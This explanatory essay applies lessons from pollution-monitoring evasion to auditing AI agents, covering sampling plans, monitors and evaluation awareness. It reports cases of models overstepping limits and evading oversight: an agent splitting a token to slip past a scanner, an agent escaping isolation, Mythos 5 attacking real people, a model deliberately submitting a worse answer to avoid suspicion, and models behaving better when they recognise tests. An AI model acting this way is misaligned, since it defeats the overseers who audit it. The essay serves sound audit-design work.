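- More than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same calendar but without a legal limit to enforce, had no gap either.
- At 490 sites where a six-day monitor was retired, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor ran and disappeared afterwards.

The retired monitors seem to have led polluters to cut back briefly on sampling days, without shifting the pollution to other days. The EPA used one sampling calendar for the whole country, so Zou knew which days each retired monitor would have sampled. After the monitors were retired, pollution rose on those days and changed little on the others, compared with sites in the same state that kept their monitors. The timing of the retirements wasn't random, but pollution at the comparison sites had followed a similar trend beforehand.

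Local governments may have helped coordinate these cutbacks. When they expect bad air, they issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. The 6,232 warnings studied were about 10% more likely to start on a monitored day. Large gaps were also more likely in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can shift production.

Monitoring every third day reduced the average gap to less than 0.3%, which Zou couldn't distinguish from zero. But he found a significant gap at sites on this schedule that were far from any daily monitor.

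### The inspector general's warning

In *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, looked for the same problem in newer data. It compared estimated pollution when each site was on and when it was off, using a dataset that combines satellite images, weather and ground monitor readings. Its site-by-site check also used separate satellite measurements.

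| Type of site | Sites checked | Dirtier air when off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | 423 | 151 | 35.7% |
| Daily | 609 | 22 | 3.6% |

Only 17 intermittent sites had significantly cleaner air when they were off. The air was dirtier when off at 173 sites, and for 31 of these, adding that difference to the official reading would move the area from meeting the particle standard to breaking it.

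The office said its results didn't indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. It hadn't excluded wildfires or other exceptional events, and its national comparison didn't control for season or location. That comparison found 9% more pollution on days when monitors on a three-day schedule were off, a much larger difference than Zou had found. Part of the difference might come from the combined dataset, because a model trained on ground monitors could make different errors on days when a monitor is off. The report is better evidence of which sites to investigate than of how much cheating there is.

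The EPA said its own analyses didn't support the findings, but the EPA Office of Inspector General said the agency didn't share those analyses. The EPA still accepted both recommendations. It stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024 and promised a tool to screen for suspicious sites by the end of January 2026.

Hiding the calendar from the public is a partial fix, because state and local agencies still receive it. These agencies face penalties for bad readings and issue the warnings that Zou found clustered on monitored days. Secrecy also fails if an auditee can watch the results arrive. Texas gave one company near real-time monitor data every five minutes, and a news organisation alleged that the company used the data to alter its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor.

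Automatic monitors that run all the time solve the problem more directly. They now cost about $22,000 a year, roughly half as much as filter-based ones. The share of particle monitoring sites on an intermittent schedule fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

### Monitors that stop when bad air is coming

In the US, state and local agencies run the pollution monitors used to judge whether their own areas comply, and each monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its required samples in a quarter. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether agencies use this allowance to avoid recording high-pollution days.

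The study began with a monitor in Jersey City that went offline for 13 days in September 2013, around the time officials deliberately caused a huge traffic jam nearby. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. But the city issued 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014, and on alert days the monitor's chance of recording data was 28 percentage points below its usual 88%.

The researchers then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties by comparing each monitor's drop on real alert days with its drops on randomly chosen dates. At a 5% threshold, about 68 monitors would look suspicious by chance, so they also corrected for the number of tests and checked the patterns by eye. The suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was already violating federal air standards.

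EPA officials suggested that agencies might be doing maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues replied that such maintenance would make the monitors miss the peaks the agencies were preparing for. Whatever the motive, the record leaves out some of the most polluted days. Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors to fill in gaps at the suspicious sites, and estimated that particle levels exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, then the annual limit, on 23% of the missing days.

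### Tougher treatment after a violation

Regulators can also escalate, responding more firmly to auditees who have already broken the rules. In one case in the Gujarat records, officials ordered a plant to close in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment 16 days later, but after two more inspections officials ordered it to close again. It then changed its production process, and officials lifted the order in June.

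Most cases ended sooner. The table uses Duflo and colleagues' regression to give the approximate chance that officials left a plant alone at a given step.

| Highest reading at the last inspection | Chance of no further action |
|---|---|
| Within the limit | 85% |
| 1 to 2 times the limit | 80% |
| 2 to 5 times the limit | 75% |
| More than 5 times the limit | 70% |

Within a case, officials were about 13 percentage points less likely to stop pursuing a plant if they had just punished it, and about 25 points more likely if it had just installed equipment. But they made little use of a plant's history. When officials cited an earlier inspection in an action, they cited the latest one 93% of the time, and recent pollution readings didn't affect how often they inspected a plant later. Nobody assigned escalation at random, so these records can't show how much it reduced pollution.

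The US evidence suggests that escalation can also encourage concealment. A county that breaks the air standards faces stricter permits, more frequent inspections and larger fines. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days was largest when recent readings had exceeded the limit, and suspicious shutdowns were more common in counties already in violation. Auditors who plan to escalate should therefore base that decision partly on evidence that the auditee can't switch off or improve for a day.

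### What carries over to AI systems

The Gujarat results support letting people with local knowledge direct some of an audit. Customer-service staff, for example, may notice odd refunds before a risk score flags them. But the threefold advantage came from plants that cleaned up because they expected penalties, so it might carry over to contractors or the company that runs the AI agent, but probably not to the agent itself.

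A predictable audit date could be even easier to exploit with software than in a factory. A wood-products plant has to reschedule production, whereas a company using an AI model could switch to a more careful one for a day or have employees approve every refund. An auditor could look for this as Zou did, by comparing audited and unaudited days in records the company doesn't control, such as a payment processor's refund totals.

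Comparing audited days with other days requires an event that happens often. Suppose the company's auditor checks every sixth day, and the agent's rate of harmful failures is 0.1% on those days and 0.2% on the rest. In 10,000 tasks, the agent would produce about 2 harmful failures on audited days and 17 on the others. If the dates made no difference, the same 19 or so failures would split about 3 to 16. Even an auditor who read every transcript would struggle to tell these two splits apart.

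Missing records are as serious a problem for AI audits as for air monitoring. If 1% of the agent's transcripts are missing, that is 100 tasks, which could hide more than the nine harmful ones the company's claim allows. The auditor should check whether transcripts go missing more often during outages, after updates or when customers complain.

Auditors of AI systems have a major advantage over air-quality regulators, who can't measure a day's pollution afterwards if no filter was installed. Storing transcripts costs much less than reviewing them, so a company can keep every one and leave the review until later. The auditor can then draw the random sample after the month has ended, so there is no schedule for anyone to learn while the agent is working. This requires a complete log that the company can't edit before the draw.

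## Auditing an AI model that may recognise the test

If an auditor selects transcripts after the month has ended, the agent has no audit schedule to learn. But many safety tests take place before release, on cases written for testing, which can look different from ordinary work. A model that behaves more carefully on those cases defeats the allocation rule even if it was never given the rule.

Suppose the auditor writes 100 test tasks for the refund agent and mixes them with 10,000 real ones. Half of the tests include a tempting opportunity to do damage, such as an administrator's password left in a customer's message, but only 1 in 1,000 real tasks does. The agent will meet such an opportunity in 50 tests and about 10 real tasks, so a task that contains one has an 83% chance of being a test, compared with about 1% for a task picked at random. The agent can behave differently on tests without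 calculating this. If training has made it cautious around anything that resembles a trap, it will pass those 50 tests, and they will reveal little about the shortcuts it takes elsewhere.

Targeted tests are easier to recognise because auditors choose them for features that are rare in real use. Tasks drawn at random from real use have the same mix of features as the rest, so they provide no such cue. Auditors can still safely pick the riskiest tasks from a finished log, because the agent can no longer react.

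A model could behave better under audit for several reasons, and each needs its own evidence.

| Cause | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Test recognition | The model acts differently because a case looks like a test | Its behaviour changes when auditors change only the signs of a test |
| Reward-seeking | The model does what it learned in training that graders reward | Its behaviour changes when researchers change only its beliefs about the grader |
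| Deliberate concealment | The model hides what it does to avoid detection or correction | It misreports its actions, and other evidence links this to avoiding detection |

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does outside tests. It could also follow its grader without ever considering whether it is being tested.

### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

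*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tests whether models follow their intended goals. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the testers look for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also study whether the model tends to distinguish tests from real use and whether it can, since a model may be able to tell the difference without mentioning it.

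The 96% figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour. Suppose an auditor has 100 clean results, and the model considered that it might be in a test in 96 of them. If the thought made no difference, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. If the thought always made the model behave well, only the other four results are informative, and they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

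Anthropic's own measurements come closer to capturing an effect on behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator examines each audit transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse those choices were than they would otherwise have been.

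Measuring how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour requires changing what the model believes about the test while keeping the task the same. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this with long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling it a correct purpose for the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

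Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. So a model that recognises a test can also look less safe than it is.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that found a large effect in the other direction. To a task with a tempting shortcut, peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested a single added line, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because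 the line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

Researchers can also weaken a model's suspicion that it is being tested by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's attempt to do this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This is better evidence that suspicion affects behaviour than counting how often a model mentions tests. But the same features might help a model notice real scams, so suppressing them could make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests.

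A model's written reasoning about a test may not explain its actions. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

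Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test. When two other Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, AISI called the finding encouraging but couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had influenced them.

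### Learning what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model could learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, rather than what its developers intend. Nobody could tell the difference as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by giving a model false beliefs:

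1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer's leadership wants the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

The researchers described the grader's preference in training documents because a model that reads about it in its instructions may recognise a test. They included a second party because a model that learns only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. They tested the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

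They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish some coding work only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
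| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late stage. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly sided with the grader on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use, though this trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

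The results are good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, because the two copies at each stage differed only in the documents they had learned from. But they cover only coding tasks, where reinforcement learning tends to be intensive and the signs of grading are clear. The 87% figure also isn't an estimate for any released model, which would normally have had safety training.

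A reward-seeking model could pass an audit of tasks with an obvious pass mark and then behave differently where it expects no grading. The refund agent's auditor should therefore include tasks with no visible scoring. Reading the agent's written reasoning would help but could miss some cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

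### Signs of deliberate concealment

Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The grader's approval might be the model's final goal, or a way to protect some other goal by avoiding retraining. To establish concealment, an investigator needs evidence that the model hid something and evidence of why it did so.

Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of a Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution, and its stated reason was that a perfect score would look suspicious. That reason makes the case stronger evidence of concealment than a false statement alone. In peralice's tests, for example, Fable 5.2 misreported numbers used in its own code, which could be concealment or a mistake.

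An auditor can look for false statements in the refund agent's reports by comparing them with payment and database records. Research on *AI control* addresses the broader problem of limiting the harm a model can do even if it is hiding its aims.

### Making audit cases look ordinary

Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic. AISI started with Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing software, and added a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company. AISI found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this setting than with Petri alone. It also checked whether models could tell the simulated work from real records of its staff using a coding agent, because a model that stops mentioning tests may still be able to recognise them.

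Another approach is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders counted the bad replies to forecast how often they would occur after release. Once the model was released, the researchers checked the forecasts by using the same graders on real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

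The new models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Among types of banned content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay also predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

Replay did less well for GPT-5.4, where many rates hardly changed. It beat the assumption of no change in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking"; the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about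 2.5.

Tools are a particular problem when auditing agents. A replayed refund can't pay anyone, so a capable agent might recognise the test by checking whether its actions have any effect. Rare failures also stay rare in replay. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, an auditor needs about 300,000 random replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so AI graders have to read most of them.

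An auditor could replay only the risky conversations. Their rare features, like the password in the earlier example, would still suggest a test to the agent. But if the agent can't tell a replayed risky task from a real one, it can't be careful only in the replay.

Companies usually can't share private conversations with outside auditors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were weaker but still useful.

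### Hiding which answers count

A company can also recognise an audit and change the results itself. A 2025 Reuters investigation reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made its platform look cleaner to the regulators.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite this case and propose an audit in which the provider can't tell which answers count:

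1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider records its model's answer to every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random subset, using encrypted requests that don't reveal which answers they fetch. Cryptographers call this *private information retrieval*.
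4. The auditor calculates the result from that subset alone.

The subset also includes some *canaries*, cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from asking the model through its public service. If the provider changes any of these answers, the auditor can detect it.

The analysis uses the gap between two groups' approval rates as its example. Let d be the true gap and ε the largest gap allowed. If the provider knows the audit set, it has to change at least

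(d − ε) × n

answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in that set. To hide one percentage point in an audit of 400 people, split evenly, it needs to change only two answers.

When the audit set is hidden, the provider has to change answers throughout the candidate set. Let N be the size of the smaller group there. The main theorem states that the provider passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

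(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

answers. The square-root term is a safety margin, because a random subset may have a larger gap than the whole candidate set. With 2,000 candidates, split evenly, hiding one point with a 95% chance of passing takes 220 changes by this formula.

This theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and fewer may be enough, so it is not the lower bound on the work of cheating that Godinot and colleagues take it to be. Ten changes would bring the candidate set's gap down to the limit and give the provider a roughly even chance of passing. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so each canary would be no more likely to expose the provider than in an ordinary audit.

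The formula also can't apply if the safety margin is larger than the allowed gap, since the provider would have to shrink the gap below zero. Judging by the published figures, this happened in all seven of the paper's experimental settings. In those cases, Godinot and colleagues assumed that the provider would remove the whole gap. The table shows the setting with the highest detection rates, which uses data on criminal defendants. The true gap is 16.4 points and the allowed gap is half that. The auditor has 50 canaries, each with an 80% chance of being indistinguishable from other cases. The last row uses a standard estimate of sampling error in place of the theorem.

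| Audit and provider's aim | Answers changed | Chance that a canary exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Known audit set, just pass | 39 of 1,389 | 68% |
| Hidden audit set, remove the whole gap | 156 of 2,778 | 90% |
| Hidden audit set, 80% chance of passing | About 94 of 2,778 | About 75% |

Hiding the audit set still helps, but a provider willing to take a one-in-five risk of failing would be only slightly more likely to be exposed than in an ordinary audit. Detection depends mostly on the canaries. With five of them instead of 50, the published detection rate for the hidden audit falls from 90% to 21%.

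The encryption adds little computing time. Retrieving an answer took about a millisecond from a small database and 3.6 seconds from one of eight gigabytes. Running the model on every candidate adds more, because an auditor who hides 400 cases among 2,000 needs five times as many runs. That is trivial for a model that approves loans but could require a lot of computation for an agent that works for hours on each task. The experts' reading time doesn't increase, because they review only the hidden subset.

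The design could also suit an adaptive auditor, because the provider commits to all its answers before the first request. The auditor could then use each result to choose the next case without revealing the allocation rule. The theorem doesn't cover adaptive selection, since it assumes a uniform random subset. The audit also depends on a candidate set that represents real use.

### When the model changes after the audit

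An oblivious audit hides the auditor's choice of cases from the provider, but the model still processes every candidate case. If the model recognises all the candidates as tests and behaves well on them, any subset the auditor chooses will show no problems, however well the encryption works.

The provider's commitment also covers only its recorded answers. The provider could answer every candidate honestly and release a different model the next day. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files, as suggested for manipulation-proof audits, would expose the switch if the auditor could check the deployed copy. But a model with the same files can still behave differently when it has new instructions, access to live payments or a later date in its prompt.

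After release, the auditor could resend some of the candidate cases through an ordinary customer account, using requests that look like a customer's. One different answer would prove little, because language models often vary their answers to the same question. The auditor would have to repeat each case many times and compare the failure rates.

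## Planning the review of a deployed AI system

Resending test cases after release covers only the situations that the auditor thought to write down. Real transcripts cover the rest, but a popular agent produces far more of them than people can read. Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000,000 tasks a week and the company's experts can read 500 transcripts, or one in 2,000. Software then has to review most of them, and the plan has to include a way to find what the software misses.

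### Three stages of reading

A cheap automatic monitor scores all the transcripts and flags the 10,000 that look worst. A stronger, more expensive model reads those 10,000 in full and ranks them by how serious they seem. People then divide their 500 readings like this:

| Group | Transcripts | Readings | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ranked most serious | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Flagged, all others | 9,700 | 100 | 1 in 97 |
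| Unflagged | 990,000 | 100 | 1 in 9,900 |

People are most likely to find harm in the top 300 transcripts. Reading a random sample of the other flagged transcripts checks the stronger model's ranking, and reading a random sample of the unflagged ones checks the cheap monitor.

Each transcript should cover a whole job, even one that lasts for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, which hid the complete token from the scanner. A monitor that scores one action at a time could pass every step. OpenAI's replacement monitor follows the whole session and can pause it.

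Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built similar cascades to catch people misusing their models. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks all the traffic, and a language model examines whatever the probe flags. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its version needed about a fortieth of the computing of its baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of live traffic. In Google DeepMind's tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, known jailbreaks still worked more than 1% of the time against every method it tried. Neither company's figures measure how well a cascade would catch an agent that misbehaves without prompting from its user.

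### Setting the random share

Suppose the experts find no failures in the 100 unflagged transcripts. By the rule of three, the failure rate among unflagged tasks could still be as high as about 3%, which is roughly 29,000 failures in the week. Lowering that bound to 0.1%, or 990 failures, requires reading about 3,000 unflagged transcripts and finding no failures.

| Unflagged readings a week | Left for flagged transcripts | Failures still possible after a clean week | Clean weeks needed for a 0.1% bound |
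|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 29,200 | 30 |
| 250 | 250 | 11,800 | 12 |
| 400 | 100 | 7,400 | 8 |
| 500 | 0 | 5,900 | 6 |

The auditor cannot certify 0.1% in a single week with any split. Even if people ignored every flag, the bound would be six times too high, so the auditor has to pool results from several weeks.

The pooled bound covers only the average over those weeks. After 30 clean weeks of 100 readings each, the average failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but one of those weeks could have had a rate of 3% and nearly 30,000 failures. Pooling also assumes that the agent stays the same. If the company updates it every four weeks and the auditor starts again each time, the team can never certify 0.1%, because spending the whole budget for four weeks gives only 2,000 readings, and even if all of them are clean, the bound is 0.15%.

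The auditor should decide in advance what to do if a failure turns up. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 readings. An auditor who aims for 2,995 clean readings and switches to the longer plan only after finding a failure gets two chances to pass the agent. For an agent exactly at the limit, that raises the chance of a wrong pass from 5% to 7.6%.

Harmful tasks among those flagged also count towards the limit in the company's claim. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000" allows at most 999 harmful tasks a week. If 300 of the flagged tasks were harmful, at most 699 of the unflagged ones could be, and certifying that would take about 4,200 clean readings instead of 3,000.

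I would not settle on one split for the whole year.

It makes more sense to read 250 unflagged transcripts a week for the first 12 weeks after a release, which is enough to certify a failure rate below 0.1% if all are clean, and then drop to 100. Reviewers can still catch a large change at that rate. If the failure rate among unflagged tasks jumped to 1%, they would have a 95% chance of finding a failure within three weeks. If it jumped to only 0.1%, they would need 30 weeks for the same chance.

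To extend this budget, the stronger model can also read 10,000 random unflagged transcripts, which doubles its workload. Suppose people check everything it reports from that sample and confirm no failures. If the model catches 80% of failures, at most about 370 remain among the unflagged tasks. If it catches only 20%, the limit is about 1,480, and if it can't recognise a certain kind of harm, the sample sets no limit on failures of that kind. The human readings remain necessary because they don't depend on the model's catch rate.

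### Keeping the sample honest

Random sampling can miss rare task types for many weeks. If one type makes up 1 in 1,000 unflagged tasks, a weekly sample of 100 will miss it in about 90% of weeks. Reserving one reading a week for each such type gives every case a minimum chance of being read. The auditor then weights the results to account for the cases' different chances of selection.

The company should also keep reading its full share of random transcripts in busy weeks, even though managers will want every reader on the flagged ones. If the monitor flags 40,000 transcripts instead of the usual 10,000, something has probably changed, and the monitor may be missing part of it.

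Another danger is that someone draws several samples and reports the cleanest. With a 1% failure rate, one sample of 100 is clean 37% of the time, but the best of three is clean 75% of the time. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the draw before anyone knows the results:

1. Before the week starts, the auditor picks a secret random number and publishes its cryptographic fingerprint.
2. After the week ends, the company publishes a fingerprint of the complete log, including the monitor's flags.
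3. The auditor reveals the number, and a public program uses it to select the transcripts.

As with a private audit schedule, the fingerprint prevents a redraw of the selection. The company also can't alter the selected transcripts, because it commits to the log before learning which ones were selected.

A minimum sample size stops a team from passing the agent after reading only a few transcripts. If 20 readings are all clean, there could still be about 138,000 failures among the unflagged tasks. The minimum must count only completed readings, because reviewers may skip transcripts that are long or confusing. If they finish 95 of 100 and all 95 are clean, a cautious auditor counts the other five as failures, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3% to about 10%.

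Even one failure in the unflagged sample deserves an immediate response, because it represents an estimated 9,900 failures in the week, with a 95% lower bound of about 500. The experts should identify what the failure looked like, have the stronger model search the full log for similar cases, and read a batch of the matches. These extra readings shouldn't come out of the random share. The experts should also rerun the corrected monitor on earlier weeks. The plan should name someone with the authority to pause the agent during the investigation.

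Rotating reviewers across tasks helps show whether a difference in failure rates comes from the tasks or from how leniently each person reads. If one person always reads refunds and another always reads database edits, it could be either. Having two reviewers independently read some of the same transcripts also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the failures that the first did. If the second reviewer's 10 are also about two-thirds of all the failures, the total is about 15. Together the reviewers found 14, which suggests they missed about one. The true number is higher if both tend to miss the same kinds of failure.

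### Unpredictability as an auditing rule

The PCAOB's AS 2301, the US standard on responding to risk, requires financial auditors to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable from year to year. Its examples include testing accounts that auditors would normally skip as too small or too safe, changing the timing of tests, and arriving unannounced.

ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, also requires an element of unpredictability in the nature, timing and extent of audit procedures, because people inside a company who know the usual procedures may be better able to conceal fraud. A revised version, which keeps the rule, applies to financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

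Neither standard specifies how much unpredictability is needed or requires a random draw. An auditor could comply by choosing a few unusual items by hand, but then nobody could calculate each item's chance of selection. When reviewing the agent, the auditor can publish the size of the random share and keep only the selected transcripts secret. The auditor can also change some of the monitor's questions from month to month and keep others fixed so that results remain comparable.

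### How AI companies review their own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI was using a GPT-5.4 model to review its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that the system had covered tens of millions of sessions and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions. Without reading a random sample of the other sessions, nobody can tell how much of this low rate is due to missed failures rather than good behaviour.

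By October the system had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers a model's life from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. The mix of safeguards changes between stages, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model, OpenAI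 depends more on the model's own behaviour and on classifiers, and after release it also investigates patterns across accounts.

According to the Japanese report, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That shortens the last step, but most of the delay in September came after a person had started checking. A company that wants faster responses also needs a rule for how long reviewers can deliberate while the agent keeps running.

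Outsiders need to check claims about monitoring coverage. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex coding agents. But a gap that OpenAI has since fixed left about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July.

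In the million-transcript example, coverage of 75% to 94% would leave 60,000 to 250,000 transcripts unscored by the monitor. These could matter far more than the 990 failures that a 0.1% bound allows. The auditor should therefore draw the random share from the company's complete log of tasks, not from the monitor's records.

Flag counts can also mislead when the model changes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to. If two models each misbehave 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases from the first and 40 from the second, flags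 fall by half although behaviour is no better. Astra's improvement may well be real, since OpenAI's other tests also found it better behaved, but the flag count alone isn't enough to show this.

These documents leave out several figures that an outside auditor would need. OpenAI's July account of replaying past incidents doesn't give the number of cases or the share of misaligned actions caught. The September overview says that monitoring Astra's external use takes significant computing power, but not how much. 日本時事新聞 doesn't give the number of unflagged transcripts people read or the number of failures they find there. OpenAI publishes individual cases under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came out with six reports. An auditor can use these cases to learn what can go wrong, but not to estimate how often it does.

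Outside reviewers of Anthropic have had narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's August 2026 report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers with this access can test a company's argument but can't draw their own sample of transcripts.

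### Detecting a change since the audit

An audit result describes the system the auditor examined, so the company needs to know when that system changes. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification for continuous auditing. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that under it, some assessments run on a schedule, while model updates, shifts in the data or unusual performance trigger others. Each assessment compares logs, test results and other evidence with thresholds set in advance.

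An auditor can detect many changes without statistics by comparing fingerprints of the model's files, instructions, tools and permissions over time. These fingerprints don't show changes in what customers ask for, so the auditor also has to compare results over time.

Rare harms are a poor choice for this comparison. Suppose the auditor runs a fixed set of tasks before and after a possible change, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level. The number of runs needed each time is about

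7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Rate before | Rate after | Runs needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

It takes much less effort to track common behaviours, such as how often the agent asks for approval, retries a blocked action or issues a refund without checking the account. A change in these behaviours is a good reason to restart the larger random sample, although it doesn't prove that the agent has become more dangerous.

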